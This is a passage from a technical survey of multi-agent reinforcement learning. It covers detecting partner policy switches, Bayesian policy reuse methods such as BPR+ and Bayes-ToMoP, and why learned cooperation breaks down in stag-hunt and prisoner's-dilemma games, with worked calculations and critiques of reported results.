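Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, use a simpler calculation, which they call running error estimation. Their agent has a list of policies that the partner might follow and a trained response to each. For every policy π on the list, it keeps a running error E and updates it after each action a in state s:

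E ← E + [1 − π(a | s)] − d

The term in brackets is large when the policy made the action unlikely. The decay d stops ordinary randomness from accumulating:

d = αe_f + (1 − α)e_n

Here e_f is the average error if the partner follows π, which is Σ π(b | s)[1 − π(b | s)] over all actions b. The average error if the partner does not follow π is e_n, set at (n − 1)/n for n possible actions. The agent keeps E between zero and a threshold. When the error of the policy it currently assumes reaches the threshold, the agent adopts the policy with the lowest error and halves that error to avoid immediately switching again.

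For the partner that cooperates 95% of the time, e_f is 0.095 and e_n is 0.5. With the strictness factor α at 0.9, the running error falls by an average of 0.04 a round before the switch and rises by 0.36 a round afterwards. Raising α to 0.99 increases the rise only to 0.40 but reduces the fall to 0.004, so chance defections can add up to a false alarm. In experiments by Mridul and colleagues, stricter settings likewise identified the partner's policy more accurately because they caught switches sooner, but made false alarms from random noise more likely.

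In their test, two predators hunted two prey on a grid, with a reward of 100 for catching both. One predator switched its target every 100 steps, and the other had to go after whichever prey its partner left. The agent with running error estimation averaged 90.0 per episode. An agent trained with a standard policy-gradient method and no model of its partner averaged 60.1, with far more variation. The detector had a considerable advantage because its list contained exactly the two policies its partner used. Mridul and colleagues assume that switches are infrequent, and they tested only intervals of 100 and 200 steps.

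The formula also fails to detect some switches. If the agent assumes that its partner chooses between two actions with equal probability, either action produces an error of 0.5, and the decay is also 0.5, so the running error never changes, even if the partner starts cooperating every time.

### Testing whether a partner plays a fixed mixed strategy

A player following a mixed strategy chooses actions with fixed probabilities, independently in each round. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (Ganzfried, 2023) combines two statistical tests to check whether a player is following a particular mixed strategy. A chi-squared test compares how often the player chose each action with the expected frequencies. A runs test counts unbroken sequences of the same action and compares the total with what independent choices would produce. Each test has a false alarm limit of 2.5%, to keep the overall rate at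 5%.

A switch can be impossible to detect from action frequencies alone. If a partner cooperates for 25 rounds and then defects for 25, its overall frequencies match those of a fair coin. But the record contains only two runs of identical actions, while a coin would produce about 26.

Ganzfried applied the method to 500 people who had each played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a computer. For 305 of them (61%), it did not reject the hypothesis that they chose each action independently with probability one third. The runs test alone rejected the hypothesis for 168 people, the chi-squared test alone for 17, and both tests for 10. Ganzfried concludes that the 61% were following the random strategy, but 50 rounds may have been too few to reveal patterns in their play.

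The test is designed for a single use, so an agent that monitors a partner by applying it to 20 separate stretches of play has up to a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The test also assumes that the partner ignores the history of play, so a partner playing tit-for-tat can fail the runs test without ever changing its policy.

### Switches that stay hidden

All these detectors depend on the partner doing something that its old policy made unlikely, and some switches produce no such evidence. Suppose an agent has learned to defect against a partner that always defects, and the partner then switches to tit-for-tat. Both policies respond to mutual defection with more defection, so every action adds ln(1/1) = 0 to the cumulative sum. The agent keeps earning 1 a round when it could earn 3. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2016) call this "shadowing". Their remedy, drift exploration, has the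 agent keep trying other actions even after it finds a good policy.

The agent can probe by cooperating once and seeing whether the partner cooperates in the next round. This loses only 1 point if the partner still always defects. If the switch comes after 100 rounds and the agent probes every k rounds, it loses 100/k points to probes before the switch. It then waits k/2 rounds on average before the next probe, losing 2 points a round, or k points in all. The total loss, 100/k + k, is lowest at 20 points, when k is 10.

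Probing is riskier in a cooperative relationship because the agent has to defect, and a grim-trigger partner never forgives a defection. An agent that acts at random in one round out of ten defects in one out of twenty on average, so it would lose such a partner's cooperation after about 20 rounds.

If the partner is learning, a probe also gives it information. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) examines a player who must use a strategy to find out whether it works, but each use shows the opponent what the strategy does. The opponent becomes less likely to repeat a mistake each time it meets the same position, so the player's past wins can overstate its chance of winning the next game.

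Hernandez-Leal and colleagues designed the R-max# algorithm to make probing more efficient. If the agent hasn't tried an action in some situation for τ rounds, R-max# resets its estimate for that action to the highest possible reward, which leads the agent to try it again. With a small τ, the agent detects switches quickly but loses reward by probing when nothing has changed. They proved that R-max# will learn a near-optimal response to the new policy if the partner keeps the same policy for at least 2τ rounds.

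The test used the prisoner's dilemma, with a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5. In each round, the partner had a small chance of drawing a new policy from tit-for-tat, Pavlov and always defect. The table gives average rewards per round over 100 games of 1,000 rounds.

| Method | 1% chance per round | 2% chance per round |
|---|---|---|
| Best response, told of every switch | 2.33 | 2.32 |
| R-max# combined with MDP-CL | 2.09 | 2.05 |
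| MDP-CL with added exploration | 2.05 | 1.94 |
| MDP-CL | 1.84 | 1.70 |
| R-max# alone | 1.73 | 1.69 |

Adding exploration to MDP-CL clearly helped, but R-max# alone did no better than MDP-CL without exploration, because constant exploration left R-max# too little time to use what it had learned. The choice of partners also favored exploration, since none of their three policies punishes a defection forever.

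Too much exploration can also reduce cooperation. In the same paper's bargaining task, a buyer using MDP-CL did best when it explored in 40% of its moves, averaging 1.80 per negotiation, compared with 1.73 without exploration. At 90%, its average fell to 1.39, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 89% to 68%.

### Detecting degrees of cooperation

In a prisoner's dilemma, the agent can see whether its partner cooperated, but in many other settings it sees only a series of movements and must work out how cooperative they are. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) built a detector for this problem in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* and tested it in two games.

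In the Apple-Pear game, one player prefers apples and the other prefers pears. A player gets 1 for its preferred fruit and 0.5 for the other, loses 0.01 for each step, and gets half the usual reward if both reach a fruit together. A cooperative player takes only the fruit it prefers, while a defector takes both whenever the reward exceeds the step penalty. In Fruit Gathering, both players collect apples worth 1 each and can fire a beam. Two hits remove a player for 20 frames, so a defector fires often and a cooperator rarely does.

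Before play, the method trains a cooperative policy π^c and a defecting policy π^d by varying how much weight each player's reward receives. It then mixes them:

π^w = wπ^c + (1 − w)π^d

The weight w is the policy's cooperation degree. It only ranks policies, so a policy with w = 0.6 is more cooperative than one with w = 0.3, but not necessarily twice as cooperative.

The detector is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence of observations step by step. Wang and colleagues trained it only on examples of full cooperation and full defection. When they tested it on mixed policies, its output rose almost linearly with the true degree. During play, the agent smooths each new reading d_t into its current estimate:

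c_t = (1 − α)c_{t−1} + αd_t

The agent then adopts a policy slightly more cooperative than it estimates its partner's to be, which makes it a graded version of tit-for-tat. Two such agents playing each other reached full cooperation in both games, even when both began by defecting.

A higher smoothing factor α makes the estimate respond faster but also makes it less stable. In Apple-Pear, α was 1, so the agent used each new reading without smoothing. In Fruit Gathering, α was 0.02, so the estimate took about 34 steps to move halfway to a new value, and each reading also drew on the last 50 states.

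To test how the agent responds to switches, Wang and colleagues had its partner alternate between full cooperation and full defection. In Apple-Pear, the partner switched every 50, 80, 110, 140, 170 or 200 episodes. In Fruit Gathering, it switched every 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 episodes according to the text, or time steps according to the figure captions. In both games, the agent earned more than it would have by always cooperating, and the two players' combined reward was higher than if the agent had always defected. Because the second comparison uses combined reward, it doesn't establish that the agent itself earned more than it would have by always defecting.

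Detection became less accurate when the partner switched policies quickly, though Wang and colleagues do not report by how much. The agent needed several episodes to recognize a new policy and adjust, and by then the partner might have changed again. A tit-for-tat player that reacts late can cooperate with a defector and punish a cooperator.

### Detection research in 2026

Newer methods can detect changes from less convenient data, but false alarms remain a problem. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva monitored only the shared reward of two agents, one of which told the other where to go. Halfway through training, they changed the task rather than a partner's policy, though both can disrupt coordination in similar ways. A detector that compared smoothed rewards over time flagged the change after 104 episodes, but it had already raised 298 false alarms in the previous 20,000 episodes. At that rate,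 an alarm would come about every 67 episodes even without a change, so the 104-episode delay is little evidence that the detector responds quickly to changes. Their own detector, which also tracks how sharply the smoothed reward changes, took 251 episodes and raised only 11 false alarms beforehand. Each result is an average of three runs.

*Epistemic Social Learning* (2026) presents a method that learns a shared set of typical behaviors during play, along with beliefs about the current partner, so it doesn't need a complete list of partner policies. Over twelve games, the method had lower total regret after switches than any other online method tested, including a Bayesian filter designed to track switches.

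*Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (Naik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured detection delay more finely. In its simulation, two robot arms shared a workspace, and one switched once between behaviors such as helping and blocking. The paper's detector combines a running memory of the interaction with errors in predicting the partner's next movement. It recognized 86% of switches within three steps (150 milliseconds), compared with 58% for a standard Bayesian change-point method and 30% for the slowest detector.

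They report that every method detected 100% of switches within five steps, but also that a quarter of one method's detections took six steps or more. The detection rates do not account for false alarms. Their detector's F1 score, which penalizes both missed switches and false alarms, was only 0.56 out of 1 in a single-run test. All the partners were scripted, and the detectors had trained on the same kinds of switch used in testing.

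Averaged across the methods, detection reduced post-switch collisions from 2.34 to 1.11 per episode. But the benefit disappeared in a further test with longer episodes, where an agent with no detector had 2.4 collisions after the switch and one using Naik and colleagues' detector had 2.6. An agent told exactly when the switch happened also had 2.6, so the remaining problem was the agent's response to the switch rather than detection.

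## Recognising a known partner and reusing a stored response

After an alarm, DriftER learns from scratch, even if the partner has returned to a policy the agent has met before. An agent that stores what it learned can instead identify which known partner it faces and reuse the response that suited that partner. *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy, 2015) sets out the standard method, originally designed for a single agent facing one of several familiar tasks. Later researchers replaced the tasks with partners. According to Mirsky and colleagues, a Bayesian belief over known types is the dominant way to identify a teammate in ad hoc teamwork.

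### How Bayesian policy reuse works

Before play, the agent needs a policy library, Π, which holds a learned response to each known type of partner. It also needs a performance model, P(U | τ, π), which gives the probability of each possible return U (the total reward for an episode) when the agent uses policy π with a partner of type τ. The agent builds this model by trying every policy with every type. It then repeats three steps in each episode:

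1. The agent chooses a policy π from the library, using its belief β(τ), the probability that it gives to each type. It keeps to this policy for the whole episode.
2. It observes a signal σ, which is often just the return.
3. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

β_t(τ) = P(σ_t | τ, π_t) β_{t−1}(τ) / Σ P(σ_t | τ′, π_t) β_{t−1}(τ′)

The sum is over all known types τ′, so a single episode changes the expected return of every policy in the library, including those the agent hasn't tried with this partner.

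The simplest way to choose a policy is to take the one with the highest expected return under the current belief. Call that expected return Ū. Because this greedy choice can stop the agent from learning more, Rosman and colleagues also tested rules that encourage exploration. Probability of improvement sets a target U⁺ above Ū and chooses the policy most likely to reach it:

π = arg max Σ β(τ) P(U⁺ | τ, π)

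The result depends heavily on the target. Expected improvement avoids having to pick one by considering all returns above Ū:

π = arg max Σ β(τ) [1 − F(Ū | τ, π)]

Here F(Ū | τ, π) is the probability that the return is at most Ū. Despite its name, this version of expected improvement measures only the chance of an improvement, not its size.

Suppose each episode is one round of the stag hunt, and the library contains two policies, hunt stag and hunt hare. A reliable partner hunts stag in 80% of episodes and an unreliable one in 20%. Hunting stag yields 4 on average with the reliable partner and 1 with the unreliable one, while hunting hare always yields 2. The agent starts by giving each type of partner a probability of one half, and it chooses policies by expected improvement. Its partner is reliable but happens to hunt hare in the first episode.

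| Episode | Ū | Chance that stag beats Ū | Chance that hare beats Ū | Return from hunting stag | New belief that the partner is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | (0.5 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.32 | 0 | 5 | (0.2 × 0.8)/(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 5 | (0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8 |

A greedy agent would have switched to hare after the first episode, when hunting stag was worth only 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. Because hare yields 2 with either type, the agent's belief would have stayed at 0.2 and it would never have hunted stag again. An agent using expected improvement would instead keep hunting stag, even with a partner it knew to be unreliable, because hare never yields more than 2. It would then earn 1 per episode instead of 2.

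In the largest test by Rosman and colleagues, a simulated drone searched for poachers among 68 sites, with a stored policy for each. Expected improvement was the best rule for selecting a policy. With three other rules, the drone's belief settled after about 15 episodes, roughly a quarter of the time needed to try every site. It settled even sooner with expected improvement, but had not settled after 50 episodes with probability of improvement.

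### Why a belief can get stuck

This use of Bayes' rule assumes that the partner's type never changes. Suppose a cooperator type cooperates in 95% of rounds and a defector type in 5%, and the agent updates its belief after every round. Each cooperation multiplies the odds in favor of the cooperator type by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Starting from even odds, 20 cooperations raise them to 19²⁰ to 1, about 4 × 10²⁵ to 1. If the partner then becomes a defector, each defection divides the odds by 19, so the agent needs 20 defections to get back to even odds, or 200 if it had seen 200 cooperations.

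The agent can avoid this by allowing for a switch. If q is its belief in the defector type and it assumes a 1% chance of a switch in each round, it first replaces q with 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q), then applies Bayes' rule to the partner's action. After 20 cooperations, q is about 0.0006, which the allowance for a switch raises to 0.0105 before the next action. Two defections then have the following effect:

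- After the first, q = (0.0105 × 0.95)/(0.0105 × 0.95 + 0.9895 × 0.05) = 0.168.
- The allowance for another switch raises q to 0.175.
- After the second, q = (0.175 × 0.95)/(0.175 × 0.95 + 0.825 × 0.05) = 0.80.

The defector type is now more likely, and would be even after 200 cooperations, because q stops falling at about 0.0006. The drawback is a false alarm about once every 420 rounds with a true cooperator, which is close to the rate for the cumulative-sum test.

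### Partners missing from the library

*Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) adapts policy reuse to partners that switch policies. Its algorithm, BPR+, adds a small amount γ to keep any type's probability from reaching zero. In the example above, with a floor of 1%, two defections would raise the belief in the defector type to 78%, almost the same as with a 1% chance of a switch. BPR+ also keeps exploring, because a switch may not be detectable while the agent uses its current response.

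A harder problem is a partner whose type isn't in the library. The probabilities of the known types always add up to 1, so an agent can become almost certain of a type that fits badly. If a partner cooperates in 30 rounds out of 50, the fixed-type belief gives odds of 19¹⁰ (about 6 trillion) to 1 for the cooperator type, although a true cooperator would have cooperated in about 47 or 48 rounds.

BPR+ therefore checks how well each type explains the recent rewards on its own, without comparing it with the others. For each type, the agent averages the probabilities of the last n rewards. If the average is below a threshold ρ for every known type, the agent concludes that it has met a new one. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues set n to 7 and ρ to 0.8. If the agent applied the same test to the actions of the partner that cooperates 60% of the time, the average would be about 0.59 for the cooperator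 type and 0.41 for the defector type, so it would start learning a new response. But a true cooperator that defected twice in seven rounds would average only 0.69, and the agent would start learning unnecessarily.

BPR+ learns a response to a new partner much as MDP-CL does, and both require the partner to keep the same policy during learning. BPR+ then simulates the old responses with the new partner and the new response with the old partners, so that the performance model covers every pairing.

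Hernandez-Leal and colleagues tested BPR+ in the prisoner's dilemma with a temptation payoff of 4. The partner switched from one strategy to another halfway through 100 rounds, using tit-for-tat, Pavlov or always defect. They compared BPR+ with a version of MDP-CL that also knew the possible policies but explored at random until one fitted perfectly. The table gives average rewards per round.

| Partner's switch | Agent told of the switch | BPR+ | BPR+ without continued exploration | MDP-CL with known policies |
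|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect to tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.67 | 0.99 | 1.29 |
| Tit-for-tat to always defect | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.95 | 1.65 |
| Average of all six possible switches | 2.33 | 2.23 | 2.15 | 2.00 |

BPR+ recognized its partner's switch from tit-for-tat to always defect within 3 rounds, while the competing algorithm took more than 30 to reach the best reward. Continued exploration slightly reduced reward in most cases but helped greatly when a defector became willing to cooperate.

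In another test, BPR+'s library included tit-for-tat and Pavlov but not always defect. When the partner began defecting in round 100, BPR+ learned a response by about round 160. When the partner returned to constant defection in round 300, BPR+ found the stored response in about 3 rounds. Its advantage over MDP-CL was smaller when BPR+ began with an empty library and the partner switched at random every 200 rounds. Over 2,000 rounds, BPR+ averaged 2.17 and MDP-CL 2.11.

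### Partner types that yield the same return

Two types may produce the same return, which leaves the agent's relative belief in them unchanged. This is harmless if their returns match under every policy in the library, because any stored response is then equally good for both. Rosman and colleagues define a type in this way, grouping tasks whose returns differ by at most ε under every stored policy, so treating the group alike reduces the agent's return by at most ε. BPR+ likewise sometimes misidentified Pavlov as tit-for-tat, since both keep cooperating with a cooperator, but it still earned the highest possible reward.

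Adding a policy to an agent's library can create a difference between partner types that used to be equivalent. If the agent's only policies are tit-for-tat and always cooperate, it gets 3 points a round with either a tit-for-tat partner or an unconditional cooperator. If it adds always defect and plays it, it can get 5 a round from the unconditional cooperator but little more than 1 from the tit-for-tat partner.

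An agent can't use returns to tell two partner types apart if its current response earns the same return against both. This is a problem when the two types need different responses. Suppose two robots get a reward only if they choose the same one of six doors. The partner changes doors, and the agent's usual choice now yields 0. The agent can rule out the old door, but it can't tell which of the other five its partner chose. If it learns only from returns, it will fail three times on average, including this first failure, before it finds the new door. If it can see which door its partner chose, it will fail only once.

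Zheng, Meng and colleagues, in *A Deep Bayesian Policy Reuse Approach Against Non-Stationary Agents*, dealt with this problem in Deep BPR+, which uses neural networks so that it can work from images. As well as the return, the agent observes its partner's actions and trains a network to imitate them. It compares this network with a stored model of each known partner and corrects its belief accordingly:

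β_t(τ) ∝ p(τ) P(u_t | τ, π_t) β_{t−1}(τ)

The new factor p(τ) increases as the partner's observed behavior more closely matches the stored model of type τ. Zheng and colleagues make p(τ) inversely proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Deep BPR+ also combines its stored responses into one network with shared layers for processing images. When it meets a new partner, it keeps these layers and trains from there instead of from scratch. In the experiments, this made learning faster and more stable, whereas starting from a single stored response sometimes led the agent to explore in the wrong places.

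Two of the three test games were cooperative. In one, two agents had to reach separate goals without colliding, and in the other they had to reach the same goal together. The third game was a competitive form of soccer on a five-by-five grid. The partner had five or six policies, depending on the game. Deep BPR+ identified these policies more accurately than BPR+ in all three games, and its advantage grew when the partner switched policies more often.

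One reviewer of *A Deep Bayesian Policy Reuse Approach Against Non-Stationary Agents* (2018) wrote that the divergence term "feels like a hack" and asked why the agent did not apply Bayes' rule to the observed actions. The agent could have, because each stored model already gives a probability for every action. The same reviewer objected that the partners switched at random and so were not strategic "in any way". For the agent, they were no different from an environment whose rules change occasionally. Another reviewer noted that every game used a grid and only two agents.

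A more detailed signal can also distinguish partner types without a model of the partner. Rosman and colleagues simulated a telephone service that had to choose the right one of 20 language models for each caller. The service had the lowest regret when it tracked each step of the caller's growing frustration, and the highest when it used only the final result of the call. All three signals they tried eventually led to the right choice, but a model of every step needs far more data to learn and more memory to store.

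### Partners that also reuse policies

*Towards a Fast Detection of Opponents in Repeated Stochastic Games* (Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers) extended policy reuse to games with many states, but its method, Bayes-Pepper, cannot learn a response to an unknown partner. Like BPR+ and Deep BPR+, Bayes-Pepper also assumes that the partner isn't trying to identify the agent. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) introduced Bayes-ToMoP, which drops that assumption. The method is named after "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others believe.

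The agent keeps two beliefs. The first, β⁽⁰⁾, covers the policies that its opponent might be using, as in ordinary policy reuse. The second covers what the opponent expects the agent to do. From this second belief, the agent works out which policy the opponent would choose if it were also reusing policies. It then combines this prediction with the first belief, giving it a weight c between 0 and 1:

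I(j) = (1 − c)β⁽⁰⁾(j) + c if j is the predicted policy, and (1 − c)β⁽⁰⁾(j) otherwise

Suppose the agent's first belief is that an attack on the left has a probability of 0.7 and one on the right 0.3, but it predicts that its opponent will choose the right. With c at 0.3, the starting value in the experiments, the probability of an attack on the right rises to (1 − 0.3) × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.51, slightly higher than for the left. The agent raises c while its win rate holds steady or improves, and lowers it when the win rate falls. If the win rate drops to a set threshold, the agent can stop using the prediction and assume that its opponent doesn't reason about it.

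Yang and colleagues tested the method in soccer and in a game where a hunter tries to reach a goal at the same moment as a thief. The table shows win rates in soccer against three kinds of opponent.

| Method | Opponent that uses policy reuse | Opponent that switches at random | Opponent that alternates between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian policy reuse | 49.8% | 99.4% | 66.3% |
| Deep BPR+ | 71.6% | 99.5% | 78.9% |
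| Bayes-ToMoP | 99.8% | 98.2% | 98.5% |

Bayes-ToMoP took longer than the other two methods to identify each policy of an opponent that switched policies at random, because it first had to infer that the opponent wasn't reasoning about it. It won almost every game against opponents that reasoned one level less deeply, but had no advantage over a copy of itself.

These results come from zero-sum games, so the agent can infer its opponent's return from its own. It needs both returns to update its two beliefs. Using wins to judge its predictions also makes sense in these games, but in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation would count as a draw, and an agent could win by exploiting its partner while earning less than it would through lasting cooperation.

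Yang and colleagues also prove that Bayes-ToMoP identifies an opponent's policy with probability 1 if the policy is in its library. The proof assumes that the opponent keeps using that policy and that the returns fit it better than the others. It therefore doesn't cover policies that produce equal returns or opponents that keep switching.

### Partners that switch within an episode

All of these methods assume that the partner keeps one policy for at least an episode, as *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. When that is false, the return can be misleading. Suppose a partner hunts stag for the first five rounds of every episode and hare for the last five. An agent that always hunts stag gets a return of 25, which is also the best average return with a partner that tosses a coin in every round. But with the partner that switches, an agent that copies the partner's last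 action gets 33.

Faster policy switching lowers an agent's reward even when its library contains the right responses. *Efficiently Detecting Non-Stationary Opponents* compares several of these methods at different switch cycles. When the cycle fell from 12 to 4, the reward fell from 563 to −104 for BPR+, from 729 to −33 for Deep BPR+ and from 303 to −172 for Bayes-ToMoP. Bayes-ToMoP had the lowest reward at every cycle length, so its extra reasoning did not help against these opponents. Bayes-Lab, the paper's own method, did better, but its reward still fell from 793 to 24.

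One solution is to update the belief at every step instead of waiting for the return. Zheng and colleagues note that Deep BPR+ could do this if it used immediate rewards as its signal, though they changed policies only between episodes. Mridul and colleagues' running error method already works at every step, using only the partner's actions. They left BPR+ and Deep BPR+ out of their experiments because neither suited a task without clear episodes, so their results don't show how much the faster updates improved on ordinary policy reuse. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) and *Efficiently tracking multi-strategic opponents* also address switches within an episode.

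In *BSI-PT*, Lee, Huang and colleagues infer how an opponent chooses its policy from one episode to the next and track its policy within each episode. In competitive games, their method predicted opponents' policies more accurately than other policy reuse methods.

*Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) applies a similar idea to games in which interests partly conflict. Its agent, HOP, infers its partners' goals instead of matching the partners to stored policies. Because the first few actions of an episode are weak evidence, HOP starts with a belief based on earlier episodes and updates it after each action.

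Even an agent that updates its beliefs at every step takes time to recognise a switch between similar types. Suppose the odds against the partner's new type are 99 to 1. If the old type cooperates 95% of the time and the new one 5%, the odds become even after about two rounds on average. If they cooperate 60% and 40% of the time, it takes about 57 rounds, and a partner that switches every 20 rounds will usually have changed again by then.

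## Why learned cooperation breaks down when partners drift or are replaced

Detectors and policy libraries give an agent some way to recognize that its partner has changed, but an independent learner has neither. It treats its partner as part of the environment, so when the partner explores, drifts or leaves, the learner sees only a change in the reward for cooperating.

### When hunting stag stops paying

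In the stag hunt, hunting stag earns 5q on average if the partner hunts stag with probability q, while hunting hare always earns 2. Hunting stag therefore earns at least as much on average as hunting hare only if q is at least 2/5, or 0.4.

Suppose a partner that hunts stag in 90% of rounds leaves, and one that does so in 30% takes its place. The average reward from stag falls from 4.5 to 1.5. A policy-gradient agent might hunt stag with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is its adjustable parameter. The gradient of its expected reward is

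p(1 − p)(5q − 2).

The last factor is 2.5 with the first partner and −0.5 with the second. If the learning rate is 0.1 and every update equals its average, the agent needs about 100 rounds with the first partner to raise p from 0.5 to 0.95. Hare earns more with the second partner, so the agent is right to lower p, but it needs about 500 rounds to get back to 0.5.

The outcome is different if the newcomer is also learning. While the agent hunts stag 95% of the time, the newcomer's gradient has a factor of 5 × 0.95 − 2 = 2.75. The newcomer's probability of hunting stag passes 40% after eight rounds, before the agent's policy has changed noticeably, and both then learn to hunt stag. But if both fall below 40%, each makes hare the better choice for the other.

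The prisoner's dilemma has no such threshold. If the partner cooperates with probability q whatever the agent does, defecting earns q + 1 more than cooperating, and this advantage grows as the partner cooperates more. A learner that ignores the history of play can therefore stop cooperating even if its partner does not change.

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, paired an agent that kept to a cooperative policy with a self-interested learner in both games. The learner used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method. In their stag hunt, where hunting stag together pays 4 each, the cooperator earned 2.9 and the learner 3.8, so the learner mostly hunted stag. Two PPO learners playing each other settled on hare. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperator earned only 0.7 and the learner 3.7.

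Morri and colleagues let their agent punish its partner by defecting for a fixed period whenever a cumulative-sum test showed that the partner was cooperating too little. In the prisoner's dilemma, the pair's combined reward rose to 5.99 out of a possible 6. Punishment showed no such benefit in CleanUp-Lite, where apples grow only if someone does the unrewarded work of cleaning a river. The pair's combined reward was 16 with punishment and 18 without it, but the results varied too much between runs to rank the two reliably.

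### How caution affects the threshold

*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda et al., 2026) argues that agents can stop cooperating simply because both are learning. In its model, two policy-gradient agents play a repeated stag hunt, and each sees only the actions and its own reward. Each agent's updates change its behavior, which makes the other's rewards noisier.

Noise matters most near the threshold. With a partner who hunts stag 90% of the time, stag earns 2.5 more than hare on average, and its reward has a standard deviation of 1.5. With a partner who hunts stag 50% of the time, the advantage is only 0.5 and the standard deviation is 2.5. An agent would need about 25 rounds of hunting stag to reduce the sampling error to the size of that advantage, so a few unlucky rounds can easily make hare look better.

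An agent might respond by becoming risk-averse, valuing each action at its average reward minus β times its standard deviation. Ganguly and colleagues show that this makes cooperation harder, because only stag is risky. Stag is then worth hunting only if

q − β√(q(1 − q)) ≥ 0.4.

With β = 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.40 to about 0.45. (The paper's formula divides the increase by the payoff spread, which does not follow from its own definitions, but the direction of the effect is the same.)

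Risk aversion has the opposite effect in some other games. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which players share a reward but are individually penalised for their own effort. In one example, two robots push an object towards a target at distance 1 with efforts a₁ and a₂. They share a reward of −½(a₁ + a₂ − 1)², and each robot is penalised by half the square of its own effort.

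Without risk aversion, each robot contributes 1/3 at equilibrium, for a payoff of −0.111, and the object stops short. If each guards against the other doing less, both push harder. When each contributes 0.4, a robot's payoff rises to −0.100, ignoring random variation in their efforts. With still more risk aversion, each contributes 1/2 and the payoff falls to −0.125.

The two results are compatible because when a partner contributes nothing, an agent's effort is wasted in the stag hunt but becomes more valuable in the pushing task. Qu and colleagues also found that agents trained with their form of risk aversion worked more reliably with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with ordinary PPO, though the risk aversion made them too conservative in some games.

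### The trust factor and its tests

Ganguly and colleagues propose making the agent's updates more cautious instead of its goals. Their algorithm, RATTL, keeps a running estimate q̂ of how often the partner hunts stag. It multiplies each update that follows a stag hunt by a trust factor:

τ = 1/[1 + βq̂(1 − q̂)]

With β = 1, the factor is 0.8 for a partner at 50% and close to 1 for a fully predictable one. Updates after hunting hare stay at full strength.

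According to the paper, this should lower the threshold by βq*(1 − q*)/Δ, where q* is the original threshold and Δ is the difference in payoff between hunting stag together and alone. In its main example, hunting stag alone has a payoff of −5, so q* is 0.70. The paper lists a new threshold of 0.58 for β = 1, but its formula gives 0.68.

Whether the trust factor moves the threshold depends on what the agent compares its rewards with. RATTL subtracts an average of past rewards from each new one. If that average matches the agent's current expected reward, the trust factor slows learning but leaves the threshold unchanged. It also moves the threshold if the average still reflects rewards from an earlier, better partner.

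When the 30% partner replaces the 90% one, the agent's past average reward is 4.5. Without the trust factor, the average push on θ is proportional to (1.5 − 4.5) − (2 − 4.5) = −0.5. With β = 1 and q̂ = 0.3, τ is 0.826 and the push becomes 0.826 × (−3) + 2.5, or about 0.02. The agent stops moving towards hare until the old rewards fade from its average. This is useful if the partner soon recovers, but if it doesn't, each stag hunt earns 0.5 less on average than hunting hare.

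In the experiments, the partner's probability of hunting stag changed at random at every step. With further noise added to the partner's strategy, RATTL with β = 1 hunted stag more than 92% of the time, ordinary PPO about 75%, and RATTL with β = −1, which strengthens the updates after stag, about 10%. Their joint rewards, relative to what a constant hare hunter would produce with the same partner, were 2.88, 2.51 and 1.27 respectively.

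The ranking was different in a separate test. When partner noise reached 40%, agents with β at 1 or 2 fell to about 50% cooperation, while risk-neutral agents and those with β = −1 stayed above 90%. Ganguly and colleagues present this as evidence against ordinary risk aversion. But they call β = 1 "risk-averse" in this test and "risk-seeking" in the other, so it is unclear whether the agents whose cooperation fell were using the trust factor.

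Neither test included a learning partner, so they show how agents cope with a noisy partner, not how two learners destabilize each other. More cooperation was also not necessarily better. If the random draws favored neither action, the partner hunted stag half the time on average. That is below the 0.70 threshold in the paper's example, so hare would be the better choice there.

### Whether collapse is irreversible

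Ganguly and colleagues also claim that cooperation collapses irreversibly once it falls below the threshold. They approximate the agent's probability of cooperating, starting slightly above the threshold, as

p(t) ≈ p* + εe^(−λδt),

where p* is the threshold, ε is the initial distance above it, δ is the partner's exploration rate and λ depends on the learning rate and payoffs. But the second term shrinks towards zero without ever becoming negative. If p starts at 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, it falls to 0.45, then 0.425, and so on, always staying above 0.4. Random fluctuations could carry it across, but the formula does not include them.

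The sign of the agent's gradient depends on its partner's probability of hunting stag, so the argument is also wrong to apply the threshold to the agent's own probability. At the same learning rate as before, an agent that has fallen to hunting stag 10% of the time would return to 50% after about 53 rounds with a partner that steadily hunts stag 90% of the time. The decline can sustain itself only if the partner has also stopped cooperating.

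Exploration alone is unlikely to cause this with the payoffs used here. A partner that chooses at random in a share δ of rounds and hunts stag in the rest will hunt stag with probability 1 − δ/2, which never falls below 0.5. In the game with a threshold of 0.70, the partner would have to explore in more than 60% of rounds to fall below the threshold.

### Exploration when every agent shares one network

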